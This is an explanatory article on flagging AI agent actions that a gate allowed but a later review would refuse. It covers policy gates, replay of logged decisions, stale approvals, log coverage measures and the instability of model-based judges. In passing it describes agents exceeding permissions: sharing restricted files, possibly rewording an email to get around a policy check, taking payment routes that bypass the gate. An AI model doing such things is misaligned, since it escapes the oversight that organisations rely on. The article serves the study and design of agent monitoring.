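# Flagging AI agent actions that were allowed but that a later review would refuse

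## What it means for a later review to refuse an action that was allowed

A retrospective flag is a notice that an AI agent carried out a permitted action that a later review would refuse. The first check may still have been sound, because new facts can emerge, organisations can change their rules, and two people can interpret the same record differently. Monitoring systems find such cases by returning to the record of what the agent did and judging an action again, without repeating it.

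### Agents, tool calls and policies

An AI agent is software in which a generative model chooses and carries out actions instead of only producing text. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as having at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. Agents can run with little or no human oversight.

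A tool is whatever that software lets the model operate, and a tool call is one use of it. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts, gives examples including internet search, internal databases, code execution, calendars and phone calls. It also separates tools that only read from tools that write, meaning they change something. Looking up a claim file leaves the file unchanged, but paying the claim moves money, and a later refusal does not return it.

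A policy is a rule or set of rules that determines whether a tool call may run. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) describe each request by its principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it touches and the context. For a claim payment, these would be the claims agent, the payment, the claim file and circumstances such as the amount. Evaluating the request against the policy produces a decision and sometimes obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit entry.

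Most schemes have three basic outcomes: allow, deny and escalate, which passes the case to someone with more authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an everyday example. According to its documentation, users write allow, ask and deny rules. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) formally defines the same precedence for business agents. Its system denies an action if any matching rule denies it. If none does, the system sends the action to human review when a matching rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the action.

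A check of this sort, placed before the action and able to stop it, is a gate.

### One claim, judged twice

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses an insurance claim to show how a valid approval can later become invalid. A claims agent may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars on its own, but payouts of 5,000 dollars or more need a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim at 4,800 dollars, and a revised estimate then raises the loss to 7,200 dollars.

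In their example, the new estimate arrives before the payment goes out, so the control software marks the earlier approval as out of date, holds the payment and routes the claim to a senior reviewer. If the payment had already gone out, the record would contain the outcome "allow", but a fresh judgment on the current file would give "escalate". A retrospective flag marks this mismatch.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper on a commercial control layer for agents, provides notation for comparing the original decision with a later review. A gate computes a decision *d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*), where *A* is the proposed action in a standard form, *P* is the policy version in force, and *S* is the relevant state of the world as the system represents it at that moment. The review keeps *A* and computes *d′* = Eval(*A*, *P′*, *S′*), where the policy, the state or both may differ. It calls no tools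 and changes nothing outside the checking software. The review flags the action when *d* is "allow" and *d′* is "deny" or "escalate".

"Refuse" is weaker here than it sounds because it includes "escalate". The second check refuses to let the agent proceed on its own authority, but a senior reviewer might still approve the 7,200-dollar estimate in full.

A second check can also end without an answer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows for three results when someone tests a record against a rule: comply, violate and undecidable. A case is undecidable when the record lacks a field the rule depends on, so a reviewer should not count it as a refusal. Re-evaluating a decision also differs from asking the agent to explain it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay, which judges a decision again on the same recorded inputs, from a rationale that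 a model makes up afterwards.

### Why the two judgments differ

In this notation, the action stays the same across both evaluations. If they disagree, either the facts, the rules, or the evaluator changed, or the first evaluation was simply a mistake.

The revised estimate is a change of facts, but not every new fact matters. Architecture & Governance's *After 'Allow'* contrasts a supplier who changes a mailing address with one who enters fraud review, and adds the case of a hiring freeze that begins after someone has prepared a job offer. To avoid reopening every past decision whenever anything changes, Bhadane and colleagues store the inputs that each decision used. A permission becomes stale when one of those inputs changes, but not when something unrelated does. It stays stale even if the old value returns, so a claim whose estimate rose to 7,200 dollars and then fell back to 4,800 would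 still need a new decision.

An action is not flagged just because its approval is out of date. If the revised estimate had been 4,900 dollars, the approval would have been based on an outdated number, but a new check would still have allowed the payment. Bhadane and colleagues tested a similar scripted case, in which the amount changes within the same authority limit, the software holds the action, and the new decision permits it.

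The word "new" covers two different cases. The loss may have been 7,200 dollars from the first day, with only the estimate too low, and a better assessor could have caught that. If a fraud review began only after the approval, no amount of care at the time would have revealed it. The log shows both as information that arrived after the decision, but only in the first case could the insurer improve how it gathers facts.

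If the estimate stays at 4,800 dollars but the insurer later cuts the agent's limit to 4,000, the claim should have gone to a senior reviewer under the new limit, but the approval is still correct under the limit that applied that day. Whether the approval complied at the time is a separate question from the one Fatmi phrases as "Would this be allowed today?" Mohsenzadegan and colleagues separate the two by tying each historical check to a fingerprint of the old rule set and sending live requests to the current one. A new rule can then change later decisions without invalidating the audit trail of earlier ones. They also record separately when a legal source became available and when it began to apply, because a reviewer who confuses those dates will find violations of rules that were not yet in force.

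This use of old records predates AI agents. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* checks the access attempts an organisation logged over the past 90 days against its current permissions and a proposed set, then reports the differences. The reference page for the matching command, Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, gives the example of "a previously granted access becoming denied". Administrators use that result to find work the proposed rule would break, and usually don't suspect that the earlier access was improper. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose the same exercise for agents, which they call a "decision diff": before a new rule set goes live, someone inspects which old cases it would newly allow, deny or send to review. If the insurer cut the agent's approval limit from 5,000 to 4,000 dollars, the comparison would list every claim between those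 amounts that the agent had ever approved alone. A long list would reflect the size of the rule change and would not be evidence that the agent had behaved badly.

In the last variant, the facts and the rule stay the same, and the flag records a difference of judgment. A second reviewer reads the file, with the same 4,800-dollar estimate and 5,000-dollar limit, and would have escalated it because she thinks the estimate leaves out repairs the house will plainly need.

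Whether a later review can refuse an action that was allowed depends on the kind of reviewer. A rule engine given the same inputs, rules and evaluation time always returns the same decision; Mohsenzadegan and colleagues make this a formal property of their design. If such an engine refuses an action it previously allowed, then its inputs, rules or evaluation time have changed, or the software is faulty. This guarantee does not hold when a different kind of reviewer makes the second decision. The same researchers tested deterministic engines, the language model Gemma 4 31B and two independent human annotators on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. The annotators agreed on every case. The engines were more conservative than the annotators, and the model's decisions were closer to the annotators' than the engines' were. An organisation that let the model decide and later reviewed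 its decisions with the engines could expect some flags just because the reviewer had changed.

A model can also handle the same case differently from one run to the next, even when its final answer stays the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a Sonnet model that handled one synthetic record, a trade with a negative price, three times. It chose to quarantine the record each time, but it called a simulated tool for escalating the matter to a human only in the first run. Comparing only the final answers would show perfect agreement and hide two failures from a reviewer who cares whether a human was told. Human approvers vary too, and Fatmi treats their approvals as a deliberate source of unpredictability that the system should preserve in the record rather than try to remove.

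### When the first check was wrong

None of the variants so far requires an error at the time of approval. But suppose the estimate on file was 7,200 dollars from the beginning, and the extraction software entered 4,800. In that case, the approval should never have happened, even though nothing changed later.

Errors of this kind can be harder to find than stale approvals. Running the rule again on the recorded figure gives "allow" every time, because the record contains the wrong number. Bhadane and colleagues concede that, in their own design, a misread amount leads to a wrong decision that is perfectly reproducible. A second check catches the mistake only if the reviewer goes back to the source document or to an independent statement of the amount.

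A first approval can also fail because the approver lacked authority. In a second example from the same paper, a commercial property submission with 8.2 million dollars of total insured value requires sign-off by a senior underwriter, but a junior underwriter approves it. The system lets him because he has access to the tool, but he has no authority to make that commitment for the company. He also relied on the agent's summary, which reduced three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines to "one material issue". The recorded approval would pass a check that covered only whether a permitted user gave it. A reviewer who had the authority rule and the three original exceptions would refuse it on both grounds.

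Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must confirm one command after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Such an approval is formally valid, but someone reading the same request fresh might well have refused it. It is then hard to tell whether the first person judged the request differently or did not judge it at all.

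A notice that "the reviewer would refuse this action" fits all of these cases, from the late estimate to the inattentive click, but someone did something wrong in only some of them. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs the facts and the rule behind both the original verdict and the later one, and needs to know who or what gave each verdict.

### Two meanings of "anomaly"

People who monitor software use "anomaly" to mean behaviour that is statistically unusual for a system. A baseline detector finds these anomalies by comparing an agent's actions with its own past actions or with those of similar agents. "Anomaly" can also mean a decision that fails re-evaluation. An action can easily meet one definition without meeting the other, so using the same word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

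Suppose the claims agent normally works through its queue on weekday afternoons, but one Sunday at three in the morning it approves a claim for 900 dollars. The file is in order and the amount is far below the limit. A baseline detector should flag the unusual timing, but a reviewer applying the claims policy would have no reason to refuse the payment.

The 4,800-dollar approval is the opposite case. It was one of dozens the agent made with the usual sequence of tool calls, and nothing in the agent's behaviour stands out, even in hindsight. The approval fails re-evaluation because of an estimate that somebody else produced. If the insurer cuts the limit to 4,000 dollars, a whole class of the agent's most routine decisions fails at once. If the extraction software has misread amounts since it was installed, a detector trained on that history would treat the errors as normal.

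A policy can bring the two meanings closer together. Under the rules of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, an action that no rule covers goes to human review, so it can be escalated just for being unfamiliar. But unfamiliar here means that no rule covers the action, regardless of how often the agent has done it before.

### Flags and gates

A 5,000-dollar limit can serve as a gate, which holds an action until the check finishes and so can stop its effect. The same limit can also be used to flag actions without holding them, in which case the effect may already have happened by the time it is reported.

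A later review can sometimes still stop an action, because approval and effect are often separate events. If an insurer's payment has been approved but not yet sent, the review can hold it and so act as a gate. Bhadane and colleagues' software checks again immediately before the payment leaves. Once it has left, they no longer speak of refusal. They class effects as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and treat repairing a completed effect as a separate operation with its own authorisation, reasoning that undoing a payment is a different act from declining to make it. At that stage, the insurer can ask for the money back or have a senior reviewer decide whether the payment may stand.

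With some effects, there is no such choice. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it should not have. A later check can help establish which rule the agent broke and who was responsible, as accountability requires, but the recipient has already read the email. A post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes this limitation as "proof alone is retrospective".

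The same post points out that making a decision and enforcing it are separate functions. A company may have software that scores the risk of an action before it runs but nothing in the live path that can interrupt the action. Such a check only produces a warning, no matter how early it runs, so it is not a gate. Real gates also delay or block some acceptable actions.

The literature has no agreed name for judging allowed actions again, and the names in use cover slightly different things. Bhadane and colleagues use "audit replay" for reconstructing a past decision from its original inputs and rules, which should give the same answer if the record is intact. They use "retrospective remediation" for what happens after a bad effect has occurred. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for whether agent records contain enough evidence, uses the term "authorization-replay". It also includes a "counterfactual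 governance question", which is whether one could still derive the decision from the record, or at least identify what is missing, if the policy or some other condition had been different. Fatmi uses "counterfactual evaluation" and, for the case of the lowered limit, "retroactive policy tightening". Readers who see "replay" in this field therefore need to check whether the inputs stayed the same. The 4,800-dollar claim passes again with the original estimate and limit, but not with the revised estimate or the lower limit.

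## What must be recorded before an action can be judged again

A record that an action happened is not enough to judge it again. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026), a team's agents share a budget of 10 credits a day. The rule denies any transfer that would bring the team's spending over the past 24 hours above that limit. The team has spent 9 credits when an agent asks to transfer 1 more. The gate allows the transfer because the total would be exactly 10.

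If the log records only "transfer, allowed", nobody can check the arithmetic a month later. A reviewer would need the size of the transfer, the 9 credits already spent, the limit, and the rule as it stood on the day of the transfer.

### From a stored decision to a second verdict

Bhadane and colleagues use the term "decision read set" for the list of everything a decision used. Each entry identifies a fact or a governing document, the value the software observed and the version that applied. The set includes thresholds, authority rules, earlier decisions, deadlines and effective dates. The full decision record also holds the action, the case, the actor, the outcome and the decision's position in the event log. For the transfer, the read set would include the 9 credits spent, the limit of 10, the version of the budget rule and the time of the check.

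The idea comes from databases, where a transaction can check before it finishes whether anyone has changed the data it read. A business decision can stay open for days, and it depends on approvals and rules as well as data.

The record must also state which version of the rules applied, which is difficult when an organisation changes its rules mid-case. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the software picks a version only if its dates, transition rule and scope fit the case. If the transition rule assigns the case to neither the old version nor the new one, the software pauses the action. A later reviewer of such a case would have no correct version to apply.

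The software rebuilds the facts from an append-only log, in which new entries go at the end and nobody edits or removes old ones. If the decision came at entry 40, the software starts from the initial state of the case and applies entries 1 to 40, without calling a model or consulting an outside system. The result is the case as it stood when the gate made its decision. Applying the remaining entries gives the case as it stands today.

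The log also labels each entry by source. Facts are observations that someone is accountable for, assertions are the agent's descriptions, and signals are judgments from evaluation software. In the commercial property case, where the agent reduced three exceptions to "one material issue", the log keeps both the summary and the three exceptions. If it had kept only the summary, no later reviewer could have found the contradiction.

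The last step is to run the rules again and compare the new outcome with the stored one.

### What replay assumes

Bhadane and colleagues prove a proposition called audit replay, which states that any past decision can be reconstructed without the agent or the model. The record supplies the action, the inputs, the rule versions and the log position, and the log supplies the state at that position. A separate theorem shows that the rules engine returns the same outcome whenever all of these are the same, because it makes no new model call and looks nothing up. Running the engine again on the recorded values must therefore reproduce the original decision.

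Audit replay needs only one of the paper's four assumptions. It requires the log to be append-only and ordered. The log entries, initial state, decision records and stored values must remain unchanged and available, as must every version of the policies, thresholds, authority rules, action registry and replay procedure. For example, an insurer that kept ten years of logs but discarded the old rules would not meet this assumption.

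The other three assumptions support a stronger claim about live control, that no irreversible action leaves the system without a current permission. They are that every registered action passes through the gate, that every relevant event reaches the log before any later action that depends on it, and that no event comes between the final check and the action. Audit replay works without these assumptions, but it is less useful to a reviewer when they fail. For example, if an agent can move money through a payment route that bypasses the gate, there is no decision to replay. If a revised estimate is still in somebody's inbox, replay will reproduce a decision made without it.

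Audit replay keeps the inputs and rules fixed, so it never produces a retrospective flag by itself. A flag requires later facts, a different rule or a different judge, and the proposition's guarantee does not cover those cases. A new rule may depend on a detail that the original decision did not use and nobody recorded.

### How a valid permission goes stale

In Bhadane and colleagues' model, a stale approval stays stale even if the old value comes back, because the software looks for any relevant event since the decision, and the append-only log still contains that event. A system that only compared old and current values would miss that a value had changed and then changed back.

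If the read set leaves out something the decision depended on, the software will keep an approval that it should have withdrawn. When the dependencies are uncertain, Bhadane and colleagues recommend a wider read set or a human review, and they accept that this means more interventions.

In Peng's example, the change comes from another agent that is also following the rules. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. The team has a spending limit of 10 credits and has spent 9 when both checks run, so each transfer is approved as bringing the total to 10. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11 credits. Peng calls this "stale authorization". If the second check had run after the first transfer, it would have computed a total of 11 and denied the request. A separate rule in the paper caps any single transfer at 10 credits, which both transfers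 easily satisfy.

To find the breach, a reviewer must put the transfers in the order they took effect and check each against the spending immediately before it. Replaying each decision separately would miss the breach, because each record shows 9 credits spent and a request for 1, so each replay correctly returns "allow". Peng's correctness condition, "policy-state serializability", similarly requires the result to match some one-at-a-time order in which every allowed action satisfies the policy just before it takes effect. The decision record therefore needs to show both when the gate allowed the action and when the action took effect. The review would flag whichever transfer took effect second, even though the two agents behaved identically.

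Human review gives the state more time to change. In another version of the example, Alice's transfer goes to a person for approval when the team has spent 9 credits, and Bob's transfer goes through while that person is deciding. When the approval arrives, the software checks the budget again, finds 10 credits spent and denies Alice's transfer. This second check uses a new timestamp certified by the system that holds the budget, because the rule counts only spending from the past 24 hours. Someone who replayed the decision a month later using the time of the replay would count none of the old spending, and the transfer would appear to be allowed.

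Deployed products have had similar faults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for faults that three agent products had already fixed. Advisories show that a fault existed but give little evidence of how often it did harm. In 5 of the 17, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover the action the product carried out. A reviewer who looked only for changes after the approval would have missed these 12. To catch them, the record has to link each approval to an exact action, including its target and content.

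Even when the approvals in a record are genuine, a reviewer can wrongly combine evidence from different ones. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to label every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to. In one example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and approval 4 covers the new version until its owner revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force. A reviewer who checks each condition separately would find an approval in force (3) and an approval for the current version (4), and might pass the change, although no single approval meets both conditions. Conversely, a stale approval doesn't justify a flag if another complete approval covers the same action, because the action was authorised all along.

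### Recognising the same action in different forms

A reviewer also needs to recognise two requests as the same action when software has written them differently. Fatmi gives an example of three requests to send the same email. They have the same recipient, subject and message, but one lists the fields in a different order, and another has a stray space after the message and an empty metadata field. Software that compared the raw text would count three actions. Fatmi's system rewrites each request in a standard form and then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that form, so all three requests get the same hash.

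Without a standard form, a gate might hold a request written one way and let the same request through when it is written another way. A search for past instances of a refused action would also miss some. But converting requests to a standard form can merge actions that differ. A trailing space is harmless in an email, but in a script or a file name it can change what happens. Fatmi reports that 10,000 trials on a developer workstation produced a single hash, which is evidence of repeatability but does not test whether the system keeps different actions apart.

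In Fatmi's worked example, the gate originally held the email for a person's approval. Replaying the decision with the same action, policy and state gives the same result, but replaying it after the policy becomes stricter or the state changes gives a denial. The stored entry contains the action's hash, the policy version, the decision, a timestamp, a link to the previous entry and a hash of the state. A reviewer can use the state hash to confirm that a saved copy of the state is genuine, but can't rebuild the state from it, so the organisation has to keep the state itself somewhere else.

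### Measuring whether the record is good enough

Nian and colleagues propose two measures for how well a log captures an agent's actions. Let *R* be the set of steps that matter to the organisation's policies, and let *C* be the steps in *R* for which the record preserves at least one field. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant steps that appear in the record at all:

ACR = |*C*| / |*R*|

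For each step *s*, let *N*(*s*) be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what the step did, and let *K*(*s*) be the fields the record kept. Record fidelity is the average share of needed fields that survive, counting only the steps in *C*:

RF = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ |*N*(*s*) ∩ *K*(*s*)| / |*N*(*s*)|, summed over every *s* in *C*

Suppose a team's agents make 100 transfers, and reconstructing a transfer takes five fields: the tool, the amount, the sender, the recipient and the result. A log that lists all 100 transfers but keeps only the name of the tool has a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity of 0.2. A log that records all five fields, but for only 10 of the transfers, has a coverage rate of 0.1 and a fidelity of 1. Nian and colleagues describe a log with full coverage and a fidelity near zero, which records little more than that each call happened.

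A rule can be impossible to check even when a log scores high on both measures. If the log of 100 transfers kept every field except the amount, its coverage would be 1 and its fidelity 0.8, but nobody could apply a spending limit to any of them. Nian and colleagues prove that such a rule stays undecidable however many events the log holds, so they add a third measure, the share of an organisation's policies that someone can decide from the record. Coverage is also hard to measure, because nobody can tell from a log alone how many actions are missing from it. Someone has to count the relevant steps from another source, such as bank statements.

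According to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), its OpenShell software logs every outbound connection an agent attempts, with the destination, the port, the program that made the call and whether the policy allowed it. It also keeps a history of policy revisions. An administrator could use the log to find every past connection to a host that a new rule would block. Checking past connections against a rule about what data the agent may send to that host would require more than the fields NVIDIA lists.

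Reviewers may also need a record of the steps around an action. Suppose Nian and colleagues' email agent searches customer records, tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log includes only the search and the final email, a reviewer cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the policy.

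None of this helps if someone can change the record without detection. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can alter entries undetected. Level 1 is an append-only log, which prevents deletion and reordering. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain after it. Level 3 uses digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. In their tests, checking actions beforehand and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Such protection shows that nobody has changed an entry since its creation, but a correctly signed entry can still contain an amount that was wrong when it was recorded.

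### Trying a new policy on old records

The decision diff, which runs old cases through rules not yet adopted, has a fuller counterpart in the offline mode that Raghav and colleagues describe for their policy engine. The engine converts each event in a historical sequence into a standard request and evaluates it against a candidate policy. It reports:

- operations that the candidate policy would have denied
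- operations that would have needed approval
- obligations, such as audit entries, that it would have generated
- events to which no policy applied
- possible paths around the gate
- gaps in what the policies cover

The last three items concern the rules and the record more than the agent. An event with no applicable policy may be harmless, but it shows the administrator that nobody has decided whether to allow it. Paths around the gate are harder to find this way because the gate doesn't record operations that never reach it. Finding them would require adding logs from other systems to the event history.

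Some of Raghav and colleagues' rules depend on what many agents have done over time. One, for example, requires approval for a write to shared storage when more than five different users or agents have written there in 24 hours, the writers are reading one another's data, and nobody has declared the storage a place for collaboration. The engine must keep running totals to apply such a rule, so replaying the decision works only if the organisation has saved those totals too.

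Running totals also make it harder to test a candidate policy, because the new rule might have changed the totals themselves. Suppose a team had a limit of 12 credits and made transfers of 5, 4 and 3, and an administrator now tests a limit of 8. The second transfer would have brought the total to 9, so the new limit denies it. If the replay still counts that transfer, the third starts from 9 and is also denied. If the replay leaves it out, the third starts from 5, brings the total to exactly 8 and is allowed. The first method flags two transfers and the second flags one, so the report should state which was used. Even the second method, which is more careful, cannot show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

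Raghav and colleagues propose a similar replay for past security incidents as future work. They warn that its results would not prove that their system would have prevented an incident. They describe this and other extensions to show what the architecture could support, and do not claim to have implemented or tested all of them.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends another way to try out a new rule: run it on live actions and log its verdicts before enforcing it. This avoids the gaps in old records because the software can collect whatever the rule needs, but the organisation has to wait for enough cases.

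### Rules that depend on the whole sequence

Some violations exist only in a series of steps. Reading a customer database may be fine, and so may sending an email to an outside address, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has completed, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across the organisation's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential deal data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. One example rule returns 1 if the agent is about to access personal data and *P* contains no check for such data.

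The score depends on the sequence of steps, but the function is deterministic, so an auditor who has the agent's details, the path, the proposed action and the shared information from that moment will get the same score. Paths can run to thousands of steps, which take up storage. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short summary that the software updates after each step, with items such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has accessed and whether a person has given approval. The summary is enough for the rules it was designed for. But if the organisation later writes a rule about one particular database, and the summary records only "highly sensitive", the auditor will need the full path to tell whether the agent used that database.

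The log's level of detail also matters. If an agent writes a script and the log records the run as a single step, checking the log against the policy won't reveal a violation inside the script.

The way the software combines several policies can also lead a later review to refuse an old action. Kaptein and colleagues compute the probability that an action violates at least one policy as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

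Suppose an organisation blocks any action that scores above 0.5, and one policy gives an action 0.3. The action goes ahead. Later the organisation adds a second policy, which also gives the action 0.3. The combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so a re-evaluation would refuse the action even though neither policy would block it alone. The scores are also hard to interpret as real probabilities. The paper has no experiments, and it describes a working product from a company where two of the paper's authors work. In that product, the scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.

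### When the reviewer is a model

Everything so far depends on a reviewer that gives the same answer to the same question. Kaptein and colleagues exclude language models from their policy function for this reason, but they allow a model's verdict to appear as a step in the path. Bhadane and colleagues similarly let a model's judgment into the decision only as a logged value. Replay then reads the recorded verdict instead of running the model again. This makes the result reproducible, but if the original verdict was poor, every replay repeats it.

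Asking the model again produces a new judgment, which may differ from the first for no reason connected with the case. Researchers have measured this in models that choose the better of two chatbot answers. The usual precautions are to fix the model version and set the "temperature", which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took both precautions with GPT-4.1 and had it judge answers to 500 prompts several times. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between identical runs, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. An organisation that monitored only its total number of refusals could therefore miss this instability.

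In close cases, where a separate run had shown no preference between the answers, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun. Where the preference was strong, about 5% changed. If the same holds for permissions, a model will be least reliable on borderline actions, where an organisation most wants a second opinion.

Other studies find smaller effects, and the size varies a lot between models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each under similar precautions, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one small model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

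Instructions make a difference too. When Yorke asked for only a verdict, without reasoning, fewer outcomes changed on a rerun (between 2.0% and 7.0%), but the shorter instructions changed the verdicts. In the plainest version, 41.6% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, mostly because the model declared many more ties. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct, and the decision record should include the instructions as well as the model version.

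All three studies concern chat answers. Whether an agent may make a payment could be easier to judge, especially when the rule is clear, and newer models may be more consistent. But the results are a good reason not to treat a single changed verdict from a model as evidence that the facts or the rules have changed. Running the reviewer several times on the same record would show how much of the disagreement comes from the reviewer itself. This is only possible while the model is still available, and an organisation usually cannot archive a model that another company hosts, as it can its own rules. During Ayyagari's study, the cloud platform withdrew an older version of Gemini Pro that was meant to be in the comparison.

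### Earlier work and the EU logging duty

Computer security researchers proposed checking access after the fact long before AI agents. Dean Povey argued in *Optimistic Security* (1999) that strict permissions can get in the way in an emergency, for example when a doctor needs a record. His system would let people exceed their normal rights, provided that it kept a secure audit trail and could roll back their actions. Sandro Etalle and William Winsborough relied on deterrence instead in *A Posteriori Compliance Control* (2007). They proposed a logical framework for verifying afterwards that actions had been authorised. Data would go only to users whose systems an auditor could inspect and who would face penalties for violations. Neither rollback nor deterrence is easy to apply to agents, because many agent actions cannot be rolled back and a penalty has to fall on the person or company behind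 the agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Kaptein and colleagues describe high-risk systems as those that make or support consequential decisions affecting people's rights, safety or access to services, so the duty will not cover every agent. They give August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

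A log that satisfies Article 12 may still be too thin for re-evaluation, because the general duty to record events does not specify recording the data a decision read or the version of the rule it applied. Kaptein and colleagues propose meeting this duty with a fuller log of every step, policy score, decision and outcome, and the policy version in force. Such a log would also collect the sensitive data that the policies are meant to protect. They suggest keeping decision records widely available to auditors, while storing the content of each step under stricter controls and for a limited time. Once that content is deleted, a reviewer can still see that the gate allowed an email and under which policy, but can no longer judge whether the email should have been sent.

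## Controlled experiments that judge the same action twice

When two judgments of a logged action disagree, someone reading the log often cannot tell which was right. In a controlled experiment, researchers label actions as acceptable or unacceptable beforehand, so they can count each judge's mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that a judge lets through. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags or blocks, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. All three measures depend on the researchers' labels, and precision also depends on how many unacceptable actions they include.

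### Approvals that later events overtake

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 event logs that they wrote by hand. Each log contains the facts, documents, approvals and agent proposals of one business case in order, along with the outcome they expected. They put failures into 27 of the cases and left the other 15 clean. No live agent took part. A program fed the logs, event by event, to two versions of the control software. One version judges each proposal once and lets the approval stand, while the other reconsiders an approval when something it was based on changes.

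In 15 cases, an approval that was valid when given became invalid later. The version that checks approvals again caught all 15, and the version that checks only once caught none. In 14 cases, the software held the action before it was sent. The remaining action was sent while its approval was still valid, but the facts changed before the outside system finished carrying it out, so the software had to compensate for the effect. Both versions caught the 8 failures that were already visible when the agent proposed the action.

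The one-time version produces the kind of record a reviewer would search for actions to flag retrospectively. It stopped 8 of the 43 proposed actions and let 35 through. A review at the end of each case would refuse 15 of those 35, or 43%. That share reflects how many failures were written into the logs, and a real insurer's share could be far lower.

The extra checking also took more of people's time, because escalations to a human rose from 5 of the 43 proposals to 14. The software also unnecessarily held one of the 15 clean cases, in which an amount changes but stays within the same authority limit.

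The score of 15 to 0 is less impressive than it looks, because the one-time version could not look at a case again and would have scored 0 on any set of later changes. A fairer comparison would be with a check that applies the current rules to the current file just before the action is carried out, without using the old approval. It would stop the 7,200-dollar claim because the amount exceeds 5,000 dollars. Bhadane and colleagues accept that such a check could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one.

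Their design should do better when the file still contains an approval that looks sufficient. In the commercial property example, suppose a senior underwriter reviews the three exceptions to the guidelines and properly approves the policy. An inspector then reports a fourth. A check only for a senior underwriter's approval will let the policy through. Software that stored the basis of the approval will hold the policy, because the approval covered only the first three exceptions. The published counts do not separate cases like this one from cases that a simple recheck would catch, so they can't show how much the stored history adds.

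The paper compares its selective design with a cruder one that reconsiders an approval after any change to the case. Both found the same 15 stale approvals. On five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, the cruder version made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals needlessly, while the selective version did neither. But the software had been told which facts each decision depended on. In a real business, someone would have to identify those facts, and the test didn't measure how often they would miss one.

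The same four people wrote the rules, the cases and the expected outcomes, and two of them appear to work for a company in this line of business. The replay is good evidence that the software meets its specification, but it does not measure how often approvals go stale in practice.

### Facts that the agent could not see

A later review can also refuse an action when nothing has changed, because the reviewer can see facts that the agent could not. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names. One of them, "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay and grades that HR left there temporarily and that only HR staff and managers may read. The assistant has no way to find this out, and it shares all three.

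Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar cases in which the requested action was acceptable. They ran five models on all 120 cases, instructing them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, and read all 600 runs. The models broke the policy in 286 of the 300 runs on risky cases. When Wu and Gong added the organisation's general rules to the instructions, but not the facts about particular files and people, violations on the risky cases fell to 122 of 300. With these rules added, violations ranged from 15 in 60 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 in 60 for GPT-5.4 nano.

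They then gave the recorded runs to a checker called Sentinel, which has the missing facts. It holds a map of the organisation's people, documents and projects, with details such as who may read what. Sentinel adds each action's effects to a temporary copy of the map and tests whether the result breaks any of seven rules. It then blocks the action, asks for clarification or allows it.

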